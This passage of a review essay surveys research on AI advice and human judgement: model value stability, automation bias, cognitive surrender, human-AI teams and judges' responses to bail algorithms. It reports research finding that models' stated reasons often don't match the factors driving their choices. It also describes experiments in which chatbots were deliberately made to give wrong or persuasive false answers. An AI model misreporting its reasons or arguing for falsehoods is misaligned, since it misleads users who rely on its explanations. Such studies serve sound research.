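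### Does a model have stable values?

All these studies infer a model's priorities from patterns in its answers. Someone who cares about privacy will usually still care about it tomorrow, or when the options are listed in a different order. If a model's choice changes with the order, it is less clear that the choice reflected a priority.

Arunasalam and colleagues tested whether the presentation of the question affected the results on a few of their tasks. Rewording the instructions changed most outcomes little or not at all, but reordering multiple-choice options substantially changed the choices of all six models. No order made the models' choices resemble people's, and most of the 30 tasks had no list of options to reorder, so option order can't explain the whole gap between models and people. Still, a precise figure, such as Claude choosing the greenest flight half the time, partly reflects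 how the researchers laid out the question.

Another reason for doubt is that a model's account of its priorities may not match its choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, which for the drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (whether patients keep taking it). The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most. The researchers then estimated how much weight each attribute carried in its choices, using this equation:

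log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the model chooses option A, and each d is A's lead over B on one attribute, from −2 to 2. Each β is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ captures any tendency to choose whichever option is labelled A. Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety, 0.4 for durability and 0.3 for adherence, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, while B is two levels better on safety and one level better on adherence. The total is 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.6 − 0.3 = −0.5, which gives A a probability of about 38%, so the model will probably choose B, mainly because of safety. If it chooses B but gives adherence as the reason, its stated reason doesn't match the pattern of its choices.

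The fitted equations predicted 80% of choices on new problems, so the choices were far from random. The attribute the model named matched the one the equation identified only 61% of the time. In some of the mismatches, but not all, two attributes mattered almost equally. In a follow-up on mismatched cases, the researchers removed one attribute's ratings from the question. Removing the attribute the equation identified changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model named.

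A doctor who asks a chatbot why it prefers one drug may therefore get a reasonable answer that isn't the main reason for the recommendation. People also misreport their reasons, but a patient can at least question a doctor who has to remember and defend what she said last week. The model's choices also weren't fully consistent. When the researchers repeated a problem with the options relabelled or the attributes in another order, two runs agreed 73% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

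Freedman and Toni cite work by Naama Rozen and colleagues in which a model's values looked coherent or incoherent depending on how the researchers asked about them. In the experiments on sources, GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to prefer outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when it chose between articles. In an experiment on charitable donations, a model's advice to people differed from the answer it gave when asked alone.

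A model might give inconsistent answers to single questions and still lean towards Western values on average, just as a weighted coin is unpredictable on any one toss but lands on heads more often over a thousand. This inconsistency is therefore compatible with the finding that the cultural tilt persists when questions are reworded. A user with one decision to make gets only one answer, or a few, so the average is a better guide to the likely effect on millions of users than to her own conversation.

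Laboratory tests also leave out the user, whose own words affect the reply. Huang and colleagues studied 700,000 real conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for a subjective judgement and used Claude itself to label the values in each, which produced a list of 3,307 values. Many depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries", for instance, came up unusually often in relationship advice.

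The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. When people expressed a positive value such as authenticity, Claude often expressed it too. Its responses were mostly supportive, and it strongly resisted in only 3% of conversations, typically when people seemed to want help with something that broke Anthropic's rules. When people asked for relationship advice, Claude more often acknowledged their concern while suggesting another way to see it.

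A model that seems to impose its values on people may instead be mirroring what they emphasise. If Ruth mentions her career four times and her partner once, a reply that dwells on her career may be following her lead. This is close to what McDougall wanted from medical software, provided that her emphasis reflects what she cares about. But it might reflect the bad week she has just had, and echoing it would then make a passing mood look like a considered priority.

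The study recorded users' values only when people stated them outright, which they did in fewer than half of the conversations, so it could not compare Claude's values with the user's in the rest. Its counts also don't show which value Claude would put first when two conflict. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23% of the conversations and "transparency" in 17%, but these figures don't show what Claude would recommend when a candid answer would upset the person asking.

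### From outputs to influence

An audit can establish that a model recommends some options more often than its users would choose them, but not how many users change their minds as a result. Suppose 100 people like the study's participants want to buy fruit, and 76 of them would go to the farmers' market without advice. All 100 ask a chatbot, which recommends the chain store every time. The audit's result would be the same whether a quarter of the 76 followed the recommendation, which would mean 19 people switched, or all of them ignored it.

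Rahman and colleagues also argue that culturally skewed outputs alone don't show that people adopt the model's priorities. Anthropic says it measured the values Claude expressed, not their effect on users. To measure that effect, researchers need to randomly assign some people to consult the model and compare their decisions with those of people who didn't.

Audits are more informative when the user sees only what the model has selected. A shopper can reject a recommended chain store because she knows that the farmers' market exists. Someone who asks for a news summary can't weigh an article that the model left out unless she has read it elsewhere, so a skew in the selection can affect her even if she doesn't find the chatbot persuasive.

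## When does taking advice become handing over the judgement?

It is reasonable to take advice because the adviser probably knows more. A person has handed over the judgement when they stop checking the advice and would have accepted almost any answer. Experiments that give a chatbot to only some participants usually use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure both how much the advice changed people's beliefs and whether it made them more accurate.

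### Why the advice has to be wrong

Suppose two nurses use an assistant to calculate 100 drug doses, and it gets 95 right. The first nurse recalculates every dose and catches four of the five mistakes, while the second copies every figure. A manager who compared how often they followed the assistant would see little difference, because the first accepted 96 of its answers and the second accepted all 100. If the assistant had made no mistakes, their records would have been identical. The difference is clearer on the five wrong doses, where the first nurse accepted one and the second accepted all five.

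Experimenters therefore give some participants wrong advice on purpose. Even then, they can't be sure whether someone who follows the advice has checked it, because a nurse who redid the assistant's sum and made the same mistake would look as if she hadn't checked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) groups earlier studies of AI errors by whether they focus on people's scepticism, their checking or their reliance.

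Automation bias, the older name for one kind of failure, means following a system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A nurse shows the first form if she gives the dose the software recommends even though it contradicts the label on the bottle, and the second if she overlooks an allergy recorded in the patient's notes because the software displayed no warning.

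Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose a broader idea, "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using her own intuition or working the answer out. They contrast it with offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for one step but stays in charge of the reasoning. Unlike automation bias, which is a kind of error, surrender can still lead to the right answer. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person using it.

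### Faulty answers to trick questions

Shaw and Nave tested their idea with seven short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a university laboratory. 121 had no help, and 238 could open a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time.

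The second figure makes the chatbot look more influential than it was. Many people would have given the same faulty answers anyway, since participants without help got more than half of the problems wrong. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot agree, counts as having followed it.

Accuracy is a better guide. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People who had one got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% right when it was faulty. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. That average includes problems on which people never opened the chat, so the drop was probably larger when they did.

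The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who had it rated their overall confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who didn't. Chatbot users who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than other users.

A later experiment with 450 people tested whether they would check advice more if they had a reason to. Half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% in the other half. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

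Faulty advice still lowered accuracy among people with incentives and feedback, from 64% on a problem they answered without the chatbot to 46% on problems where its advice was wrong. In the first experiment, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow faulty advice, and those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether answers were right or wrong, but a careful person often prefers not to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants that tested whether AI changes this preference.

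The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Written descriptions of films rarely mention such details, so language models tend to invent them. The model used in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got the questions wrong. It answered that Monica drives a Fiat 500, but she drives a blue Toyota Aygo. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty.

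In the first experiment, people without AI withheld 36% of their answers, while those who could consult it withheld 6%. The tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded earlier. This time the shares were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added money for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything if they withheld an answer. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically next to each question.

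| Experiment | Withheld, without AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice), no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (automatic advice), money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

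When no money was at stake, access to AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the three experiments, but raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 in Study 2, the only one that measured it.

Money helped a little. People asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, compared with 5.3) and got more answers right when AI was available. The researchers had predicted that money would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers among people with AI than among people without it, but they found no significant difference in any of the three experiments.

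A right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone less than 50% sure of an answer should have withheld it. In Study 3, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

Whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could have known when they did it. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all three failed on the question about Monica's car but were often right about the other films. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films had some reason to expect a good answer. Few participants can have shown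 automation bias in the strict sense, since most of them had no information that contradicted the advice.

Two results are harder to excuse. Correct answers fell by two-thirds, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. The prospect of losing 10 cents also made people more careful, even though it gave them no new information about the AI's reliability, so some had evidently been accepting answers they were capable of doubting.

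### Why advice can raise confidence or lower it

In other circumstances, AI advice makes people less confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player, predicted how much the other player had given in return, and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had set above or below the participant's prediction. Participants' confidence fell, and it fell further among those who rejected the estimate.

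The same adviser can have both effects. Suppose a quiz question has two possible answers, and a chatbot gets 80% of such questions right. A man who has no idea which answer is right is 50% confident in either one. If he reasons correctly, he takes the chatbot's answer and becomes 80% confident in it.

A woman who is 90% sure of her answer has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. The chatbot is four times as likely to disagree with her when she is wrong (80%) as when she is right (20%), assuming their mistakes are unrelated. If it disagrees, her odds fall to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. She should keep her answer but be less sure of it, like the people who rejected the estimate in Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment.

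Someone who starts out 60% confident in his own answer should change his mind. The odds that he is right fall from 6:4 to 6:16, so he is now about 73% confident in the chatbot's answer, which is more than he was in his own.

The film questions were so obscure that most people were in the first man's position. In the money experiment, everyone had already made a prediction, and the estimate always contradicted it. The two experiments also measured confidence in different things, since participants who copied an animal's name from a chatbot were rating the chatbot's answer and those who kept their own prediction were rating themselves.

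*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes reliance as weighing confidence in the system against confidence in oneself. Soleimanof and Neufeld's results partly fit this. Among people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. But their experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have happened anyway when people were asked a second time.

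The arithmetic justifies higher confidence only if the adviser is right 80% of the time, and people may misjudge its accuracy. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people trusted an AI more when it gave high confidence ratings, even if its answers were inaccurate.

People can become much more confident in their answers after talking to an AI without becoming more accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students later discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. For the last conversation, the researchers picked a question on which the student had felt very unsure and told the model to argue for the answer the student had not chosen. The students' average confidence rose from 21 to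 76 out of 100, and 79% of them switched to the model's answer. Their accuracy on these questions was 51% before the conversations and 47% afterwards.

### Noticing that an adviser is unreliable

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students found out the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, 95% of those whose assistant had always been right accepted its answer, compared with 80% of those whose assistant had been right half of the time and 61% of those whose assistant had always been wrong.

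In a survey afterwards, the students reported fairly accurately how often their assistant had been wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it had made mistakes or followed instructions to mislead them.

Without feedback, people did not learn even this much. Jones and colleagues report that across their four experiments, people who received feedback accepted 67% of a reliable assistant's answers and 21% of an unreliable one's. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people accepted the unreliable assistant's answers no less often. The conversations themselves evidently did little to help people spot false claims. In the first experiment, the model was about as persuasive in the last conversation when it argued for a false answer (82%) as when it argued for a true one (76%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

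People do seem to assess the reasons an AI gives for its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. But a language model can often produce good-sounding reasons for a false answer, so people are more likely to miss an error when it is well argued.

In other studies, people use advice too little. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) summarises a study in which people adapted to the advice they received but used it less than they could have. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in earlier experiments people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, whereas averaging the two estimates would have moved them halfway.

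A person who can't tell good advice from bad will sometimes reject helpful advice and sometimes accept misleading advice. The quality of the advice and whether participants had already formed their own answer largely determine which error researchers find.

### Advice about people's own lives

Most personal questions have no answer that researchers can mark as right. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, instead asked people what they did after talking to a chatbot. They recruited 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

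Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. In the control group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions, 59.5% said the same. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People with the most serious problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% still reported doing so.

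Participants were also about as likely to follow advice with large consequences as advice with small ones. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a possible sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. But good advice about a serious matter is still worth following. People should check advice more when the stakes are higher, but the trial did not measure how much participants checked.

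The trial also cannot show whether participants relied on the advice sensibly or handed over their judgement, because the researchers did not deliberately give anyone bad advice. A filter replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, though it replaced only 0.09% of the model's messages. If the remaining advice was mostly sensible, someone who thought it over carefully and someone who obeyed it blindly would both have reported following it.

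The 75.6% figure is also self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Others may have done what they already intended to do. For example, someone who agreed with the chatbot that she should see a doctor about her knee might already have booked the appointment.

Following the advice had no clear benefit for well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who didn't, but this was equally true in the control group. Those who followed the advice may have been more motivated to change something in their lives. General well-being is also a demanding test for one conversation, since good advice about a sore knee may not make anyone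 noticeably happier within three weeks.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. If people could reliably tell good advice from bad, the combination should have done better than either alone, because they would have accepted the AI's answers where it was stronger and used their own where they were stronger.

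*Humans and AI* (2024), published by the researchers' own business school, MIT Sloan, reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making tasks but showed promise in creative ones. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) adds that combinations came out ahead where people already outperformed the AI. Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, so they mainly concern more specialised systems.

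The average doesn't mean that AI made people worse at their tasks. Suppose a doctor working alone correctly classifies 70 of 100 scans as showing cancer or not, and the software correctly classifies 85. When she works with the software, she overrules it 20 times. The software is wrong in 8 of these cases and right in 12. Together they get 85 + 8 − 12 = 81 scans right, which is 11 more than the doctor alone but 4 fewer than the software alone.

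When a question has two possible answers, a person working with the software is more accurate than the software alone only if more than half of the person's overrides correct a mistake. This gets harder as the software improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its faulty answers and 7.3% of its correct ones. If they rejected answers at the same rates from an assistant that was wrong 5 times in 100, they would reject about one wrong answer and seven right ones. People can therefore make avoidable mistakes by overruling the software too often, as well as by deferring to it too readily.

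Overruling a system well takes skill, and depending on the system may weaken that skill. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on doctors who perform endoscopies, which use a camera to examine the inside of the body. It suggests that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI's recommendations can become worse at diagnosing without it. This danger differs from surrender in a single decision. A hospital may keep a doctor in charge to catch what the software misses, but if her diagnostic skill has declined, she may miss it too, even when she looks carefully.

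Clinicians also have training, colleagues and legal duties that participants in a film quiz lack, so their rates of following bad advice could be quite different. Marcoccia and colleagues mention research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who were accountable for their accuracy made fewer automation bias errors. Accountability is a normal part of a doctor's job, but it can also give doctors a reason to follow recommendations they privately doubt.

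### How far the experiments represent ordinary use

The film questions and the trick problems greatly exaggerate how often a good chatbot is wrong. This makes them useful for detecting surrender but misleading about what it costs on an average day. Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough correction. If a chatbot is right a share *a* of the time, and people use it as they did in the first experiment, their expected accuracy is:

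accuracy = 71.0% × a + 31.5% × (1 − a)

This equals 45.8%, the score of people without a chatbot, when *a* is about 0.36, so people would do better with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would get about 69% of the problems right, which is 23 points higher on average than without it. They would gain this with the same careless habits that lowered their scores by 14 points when the advice was faulty.

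The calculation assumes that people would check a good chatbot as much as they checked this one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether "I don't know" would become as rare if the advice were usually right. A long run of correct answers could make people check even less. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, though, reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so correct answers may not raise it much further.

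A model's average accuracy also doesn't show where its mistakes are. Errors tend to occur where the model lacks information, such as details visible in a film but absent from descriptions of it. Personal questions often leave out information too. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her sister treated her unfairly gives only her own side of the story, so the advice may be worse than the chatbot's record on science questions would suggest.

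People also get much less feedback in ordinary use than in a laboratory. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* notes that the personal questions in Anthropic's data included medication doses, infant care and credit card debt. A wrong dose may show its effects within hours, but bad advice about debt may take years to do harm, and by then a lost job or a rise in interest rates could equally be to blame. If Ruth accepts a chatbot's estimate that her relationship has a 60% chance of lasting, and the relationship ends, she won't know whether the estimate was wrong, because it allowed a 40% chance of that.

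## How can a recommendation change a decision without changing beliefs?

A doctor may read "scan recommended", learn nothing new from it, and order the scan anyway because she imagines having to explain to a lawyer why she skipped it. Her estimate of the patient's risk hasn't changed, but she now has more to lose if she wrongly skips the scan. McLaughlin and Spiess call preferences like hers recommendation-dependent, meaning that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if she made it against a recommendation.

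### The price of a mistake made against advice

The model is a game between a "principal", who might be a court administrator, and a judge. The principal designs software that reads each case file and recommends either the safe action (detain) or the risky one (release). The software uses patterns in past cases that the judge has never seen. The judge sees the recommendation along with something the software lacks, such as how the defendant answers her questions. She then decides whether to detain or release the defendant, and the outcome follows.

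The two players agree on the public loss from each mistake, which is c_I for a needless detention and c_II for a release followed by a crime. But the judge also bears a personal loss, Δ_II, if she releases someone against a recommendation to detain and he commits a crime. She bears a different personal loss, Δ_I, if she detains someone against a recommendation to release and he would not have committed a crime.

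A recommendation can now affect her in two ways. It may contain information, which changes her estimate p of the risk, and it changes the threshold with which she compares p. After a "safe" recommendation, releasing the defendant has an expected cost to her of p × (c_II + Δ_II), and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_I. These are equal when p is:

threshold after "safe" = c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

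The same reasoning after a "risky" recommendation gives:

threshold after "risky" = (c_I + Δ_I) / (c_I + c_II + Δ_I)

Suppose that c_I is 1, c_II is 3 and Δ_II is 2. Without Δ_II, the judge's threshold would be 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. After a recommendation to detain, it falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. Suppose she puts a defendant's risk at 20%, after accounting for any information the software might have that she lacks. She now detains him, although she would have released him at the original threshold.

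Detention is the worse decision for the public. If the judge released 100 such defendants, 20 would go on to cause harm, for a total loss of 60. If she detained all 100, 80 would be detained needlessly, for a total loss of 80. She detains them because the extra loss raises her own total for releasing them to 100 (20 × 5).

A recommendation to release has the opposite effect. If Δ_I is 1, the threshold rises to 2/5, or 40%, and the judge releases a defendant with a 30% risk whom she would otherwise have detained.

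McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow recommendations more often as these extra penalties grow. If the penalties are large enough, the judge departs from the advice only when she is sure it is wrong. Most of what she noticed in the courtroom then doesn't affect the outcome, even though being able to notice it was a good reason to leave the decision to her.

They also prove that a recommendation can be worse than none. For example, a recommendation that contains almost no information might raise the judge's estimate from 19% to 20% and lead her to detain a defendant she would otherwise have released. If she had no extra consequences to fear, a recommendation she understood correctly could never make her decisions worse on average, because she could always ignore it.

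### Blame and loss aversion

Going against a recommendation is harder partly because of how other people may react. A doctor who faces a malpractice claim has to show that she didn't depart from accepted practice, which is easier if her decision matched the software's recommendation. A manager whose new employee turns out badly will find the hire harder to explain if it went against a test's recommendation.

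Decision-makers usually face this kind of blame for only one of the two mistakes. If a judge detains a harmless man, nobody sees that he would have turned up for trial. If a manager rejects a good applicant, the applicant does well somewhere else. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore expect Δ_II, the penalty for taking a risk against cautious advice, to be larger than Δ_I in many institutions. A system that recommends caution would then distort decisions more than one that recommends taking a chance.

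The other source is loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. In the model, gains and losses are measured against the result the judge would have got by following the recommendation. If the advice was to detain, releasing a harmless man is a gain of 1 and releasing a dangerous one is a loss of 3. If losses count five-thirds as much as gains, the loss of 3 feels like a loss of 5, which has the same effect as adding the 2 in the example above.

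With the same degree of loss aversion, a recommendation to release would raise her threshold from 25% to about 36%. She would therefore do whatever the software recommended for any defendant whose risk she puts between 17% and 36%.

The remedy depends on which explanation applies. If nobody else could see the recommendation, a judge who worried only about blame would stop worrying, but a loss-averse judge would still measure her mistakes against it.

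McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a version in which every departure from the advice carries a penalty, even when the departure is correct. Software that requires a written justification for each override has roughly this effect. A tired user may then follow a recommendation she knows is wrong.

### Why it can help to withhold advice

A designer who knows that judges are afraid to release people against the software's advice can make it recommend detention less often. The best recommendation can therefore differ from the decision the software would make on its own.

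The designer can also add a third answer, "don't know", as other researchers have proposed for software that predicts sepsis. The judge then knows that the case is close and has no recommendation to defy. If the third answer has no drawback of its own, there is always a way to use it that does at least as well as either the judge or the software alone. On average, the combinations of people and AI that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did worse than the better of the two alone.

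Many systems show a number instead of a recommendation, but people may treat a high number as advice to be careful. McLaughlin and Spiess find that hiding the number can then help when it is close to the decision threshold. Suppose the software puts a defendant's risk at 26%, just above the 25% threshold at which the judge usually detains people. In court she sees that his mother has come to take him home, and she lowers her estimate to 20%. If her screen shows the 26%, she takes it as advice to detain and her threshold drops to 17%, so she detains him. If the screen shows only that the case is close, her threshold stays at 25% and she releases him.

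Hiding the number also deprives the judge of information, so it makes sense only where the number does little to settle which action is better. For a judge without recommendation-dependent preferences, hiding it would make decisions worse. The approach also works only if the judge doesn't take a missing number as a warning, as she would soon learn to do if the software mostly withheld it for dangerous defendants.

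These results come from mathematics, not from a trial with real users. They also assume the designer and the judge agree on c_I and c_II. If the two disagree, the extra cost may serve the designer's purpose, because it pulls the judge towards the designer's view of which mistake is worse.

### The natural experiment in Kentucky

Kentucky's legislature disagreed with its judges about how lenient to be. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that the June 2011 recommendation to set no money bail covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously set no money bail in only 32%. To match the judges' existing practice, the law would have recommended no money bail for scores below 4, but it did so for scores below 14.

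The law is a useful experiment because judges could already hear the same risk categories before it took effect. Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law directed police to stop making arrests. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share of lenient decisions rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

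This comparison probably overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk category. Doing so had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing the category for the first time.

Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points are much like those with 14, but after the law took effect in June 2011, only those with 13 were recommended for leniency. Judges were then 12.7 percentage points more lenient just below the cut-off than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. That leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

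The last step corrected for judges who had ignored the categories before the law. The recommendation was the same on both sides of the boundary between low and moderate risk, so apart from small differences between the defendants, any gap there reflected the category itself. That gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the categories in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). With this correction, the effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient decisions, the recommendation increased leniency by 30–40% in such marginal cases. These figures are from the April 2025 version of the paper, and earlier drafts gave different ones.

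The range is less exact than it looks, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 could easily be due to chance. But a simpler test supports the same conclusion. When people arrested for a misdemeanour had a score of zero, judges can have learned very little from the category, since these defendants had almost no record. Lenient decisions in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

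Judges could also override the recommendation by giving the court officer on the phone a reason as short as "flight risk". Even after the law, they set money bail for more than half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants.

### Cover or information?

Albright compares two explanations of how recommendations affect judges. If they only inform judges about risk, this recommendation should have changed nothing, because the judges already knew the risk categories. If it made a release that went wrong less damaging to the judge, leniency should have increased for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones, which is what happened.

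In this account, following the recommendation reduces the blame for a mistake, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model going against it adds blame. The two are hard to tell apart from decisions alone because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. Reducing c_II from 3 to 1.5 raises the threshold from 25% to 40%, just as adding a Δ_I of 1 did.

The direct evidence that judges wanted protection from blame is anecdotal. Albright quotes a report that New York City judges "routinely stated" in court, during attempts at bail reform, that the law had forced them to release people. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had been out of line with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described the same pressure in mental health care, saying it is hard to let someone go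 after software has rated them high risk.

Albright's test doesn't fully rule out another explanation, that the recommendation changed judges' beliefs about risk. Kentucky's judges knew that a defendant was "moderate risk", but not what probability this stood for. When the legislature recommended release for such defendants, judges could have inferred that the risk was lower than they had assumed. This inference is less plausible for the misdemeanour defendants with a score of zero, whom judges would have considered low-risk anyway. Judges may also have become more lenient because they thought that elected legislators were entitled to decide how much risk to accept.

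Other evidence also suggests that recommendations matter, but it doesn't settle why. Albright cites a study by David Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where the release rate halved after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency's risk predictions changed at the same time, so he couldn't separate the two effects. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines and found that recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low still changed sentences. An arithmetic mistake carries no information about the offender, but a judge who didn't notice it might have thought the resulting recommendation did.

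### Scores that draw attention to risk

A score may change how people weigh risk even if it comes with no recommendation and they face no blame. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) starts from the premise that many public decisions must balance reducing risk against other aims. Detaining a defendant may prevent a crime, but the defendant may also lose his job. The score measures only the risk of crime, and the worry is that a judge who sees it will give less attention to the harm of detention.

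In the earlier example, suppose the judge at first counts needless detention as 1 and a harmful release as 3. If seeing the score makes the lost job less vivid, and she now counts needless detention as only 0.5, her threshold for detention falls from 25% to 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. She would then detain the defendant, whose risk she accurately estimates at 20%, without any recommendation to do so.

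According to McLaughlin and Spiess, Green and Chen's laboratory experiment showed that risk assessments can make people too sensitive to perceived risk, to the detriment of other things that matter to a good decision. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS about joint work with Green, describes controlled experiments on pretrial release and lending. Participants who saw algorithmic risk assessments became more risk-averse and showed additional bias in their decisions.

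Laboratory participants don't stand for re-election, so fear of the public is an unlikely explanation for their caution. But they also haven't seen many defendants or heard what happens to them in jail, as an experienced judge has, and that experience may make a judge harder to distract from the harms of detention. If the effect carries over to courts, an accurate score could improve a judge's predictions but make her decisions worse, and removing the explicit recommendation wouldn't prevent this.

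### How good are judges' overrides?

When a judge gives up her own judgement, that is a loss only if the judgement was worth having. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The data cover October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Judges detained 12% of the low-risk defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, and released 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it recommended for detention.

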